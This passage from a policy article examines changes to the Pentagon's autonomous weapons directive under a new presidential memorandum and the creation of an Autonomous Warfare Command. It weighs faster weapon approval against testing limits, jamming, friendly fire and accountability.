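The order contains little about what the update should change. It requires the adoption of AI to be "deliberate" and to respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for rigorous testing as well as faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". The senior review could count as one of those barriers or as part of the rigour. In July, Just Security published an argument for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them, on the grounds that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons"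 meant.

One definition in the memorandum could even make the rules stricter. The memorandum requires the AI that the military adopts to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If the new directive applied that definition to each weapon in flight, an AI-equipped missile that had lost its data link would not meet it. An unmanned ship with several working links would meet it more easily. The definition is probably not meant to apply that way, since it would exclude many weapons that the military already uses.

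Another part of the memorandum extends the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute to other suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Where the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the new memorandum also rescinded one on AI that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024.

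A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, asked Hegseth whether the department had properly analysed the risks of changing the rules so quickly. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon office, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and that he requested answers by 26 June.

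Gallego argued mainly on military grounds. If an American weapon killed allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the military had fielded too quickly. With an anti-ship missile, for instance, an enemy might make an allied ship look or sound like one of its own. The missile's makers could test for that trick only if they thought of it and had time.

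### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as saying in his speech that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". A four-star officer will lead the command, which would join the 11 existing combatant commands.

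A memo of 30 November set the first deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not act.

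Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army, Navy and Air Force's powers to buy equipment and manage careers. This could create a gap in the 2023 directive, which makes the service secretaries, the heads of defence agencies and the commander of Special Operations Command responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. The directive gives other combatant commanders rules for using weapons but doesn't make them responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command developed an armed ship itself, the directive would need an amendment to make clear who had to submit it.

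The command is less likely to affect LRASM. Its stated mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", whereas LRASM is a sophisticated missile that crewed aircraft carry and the Navy already manages. The command would have more effect on LRASM if its unmanned aircraft or ships took over finding the missile's targets.

### Whether approval should be faster

The case for faster approval starts with the speed of combat, but how fast a weapon must react is a separate question from how fast it is approved. A weapon such as Phalanx may have to react within seconds, and the directive already exempts supervised defensive weapons for that reason. Approval takes place long before the battle, so speeding it up would not help a missile react, but it could put a better missile into service while its software is still suited to the enemy.

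An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an enemy introduces a new decoy or radar at random, once every six months on average. If approval takes T months, the chance that the enemy has changed nothing by the time it is complete is:

P = e^(−T/6)

The chance is about 61% if approval takes three months and about 14% if it takes twelve. The directive already reduces this problem for weapons that have passed senior review, because they need another review only if a change takes them substantially outside what the officials approved. Adding an entry to a target library probably wouldn't do that. The Pentagon refuses to discuss individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much delay they cause.

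Jamming is a better reason for autonomy, because a weapon that has to wait for a person's approval is useless if an enemy can block the message. But jamming also prevents a person from stopping a mistake. If a weapon chose its own targets when it lost contact, an enemy could trigger that behaviour at any time by jamming it, including when neutral ships were nearby.

Supporters also point to rivals. The White House memorandum says competitors have gone on deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it gives no examples. The war in Ukraine shows how effective cheap drones can be. The Korea Times reports an estimate that they cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but it credits them with letting people carry out strikes remotely. This is much better evidence for buying more drones than for letting them select targets.

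Opponents worry most about weapons that have not been tested enough. Cheap drones are easier to test thoroughly than LRASM because the military can afford to launch far more of them. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon chooses the wrong target less than once in a thousand attacks, testers need about 3,000 attacks without an error. They could run that many with a small drone, but not with LRASM, which has flown about 30 times in public tests. But using more drones also leads to more mistakes. At one error in a thousand attacks, 10,000 drones would attack about ten wrong targets.

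Friendly fire is harder to test for, because it often depends on which allies are present and whether their equipment is working. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British jet whose identification equipment had failed. An armed ship hunting submarines would face a similar problem with allied submarines, which try not to be identified. Its operators would need to know where those submarines were, and a quicker software review would not give them that information.

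Faster approval could also make responsibility less clear. Under current rules, three named officials confirm that testing and training are adequate before a commander uses an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon shortened or waived that step, the commander would still be responsible for the attack, as the targeting doctrine requires, but would know less about how the weapon was likely to behave. The officials who decided to field it sooner would have done more to create the risk, and might be harder to identify afterwards.
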